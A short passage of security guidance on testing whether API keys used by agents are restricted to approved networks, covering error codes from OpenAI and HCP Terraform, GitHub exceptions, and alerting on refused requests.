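An operator can test the restriction safely by making a harmless request, such as asking OpenAI for its list of models, with a temporary key that has few permissions. The key should belong to the agents' project, because another project may have a different list of approved networks. The operator first confirms that the key works from an agent's machine, then tries it from a computer on an unapproved network and revokes it afterwards.

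The second request should fail because of its address, which OpenAI reports as `ip_not_authorized`. A 401 status code alone doesn't confirm this, since services commonly return it for an incorrect key too. HCP Terraform returns 404, which normally means a page doesn't exist, so a test or alarm that looks only for 401 would miss its refusals. If the request succeeds, the operator should check that the list is on and applies to that key, then allow for the service's delay and try again.

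The operator should repeat the test for each service and each type of credential, because exceptions like GitHub's can leave one type unrestricted even when the service correctly blocks another. Testing again after every change to the network or the list would catch a restriction that someone turned off by mistake.

The test from the unapproved machine also shows whether anyone would notice a theft. It should alert someone who can revoke the key. If the service reports the refusal only to the sender, a real thief's attempt won't alert the operator.
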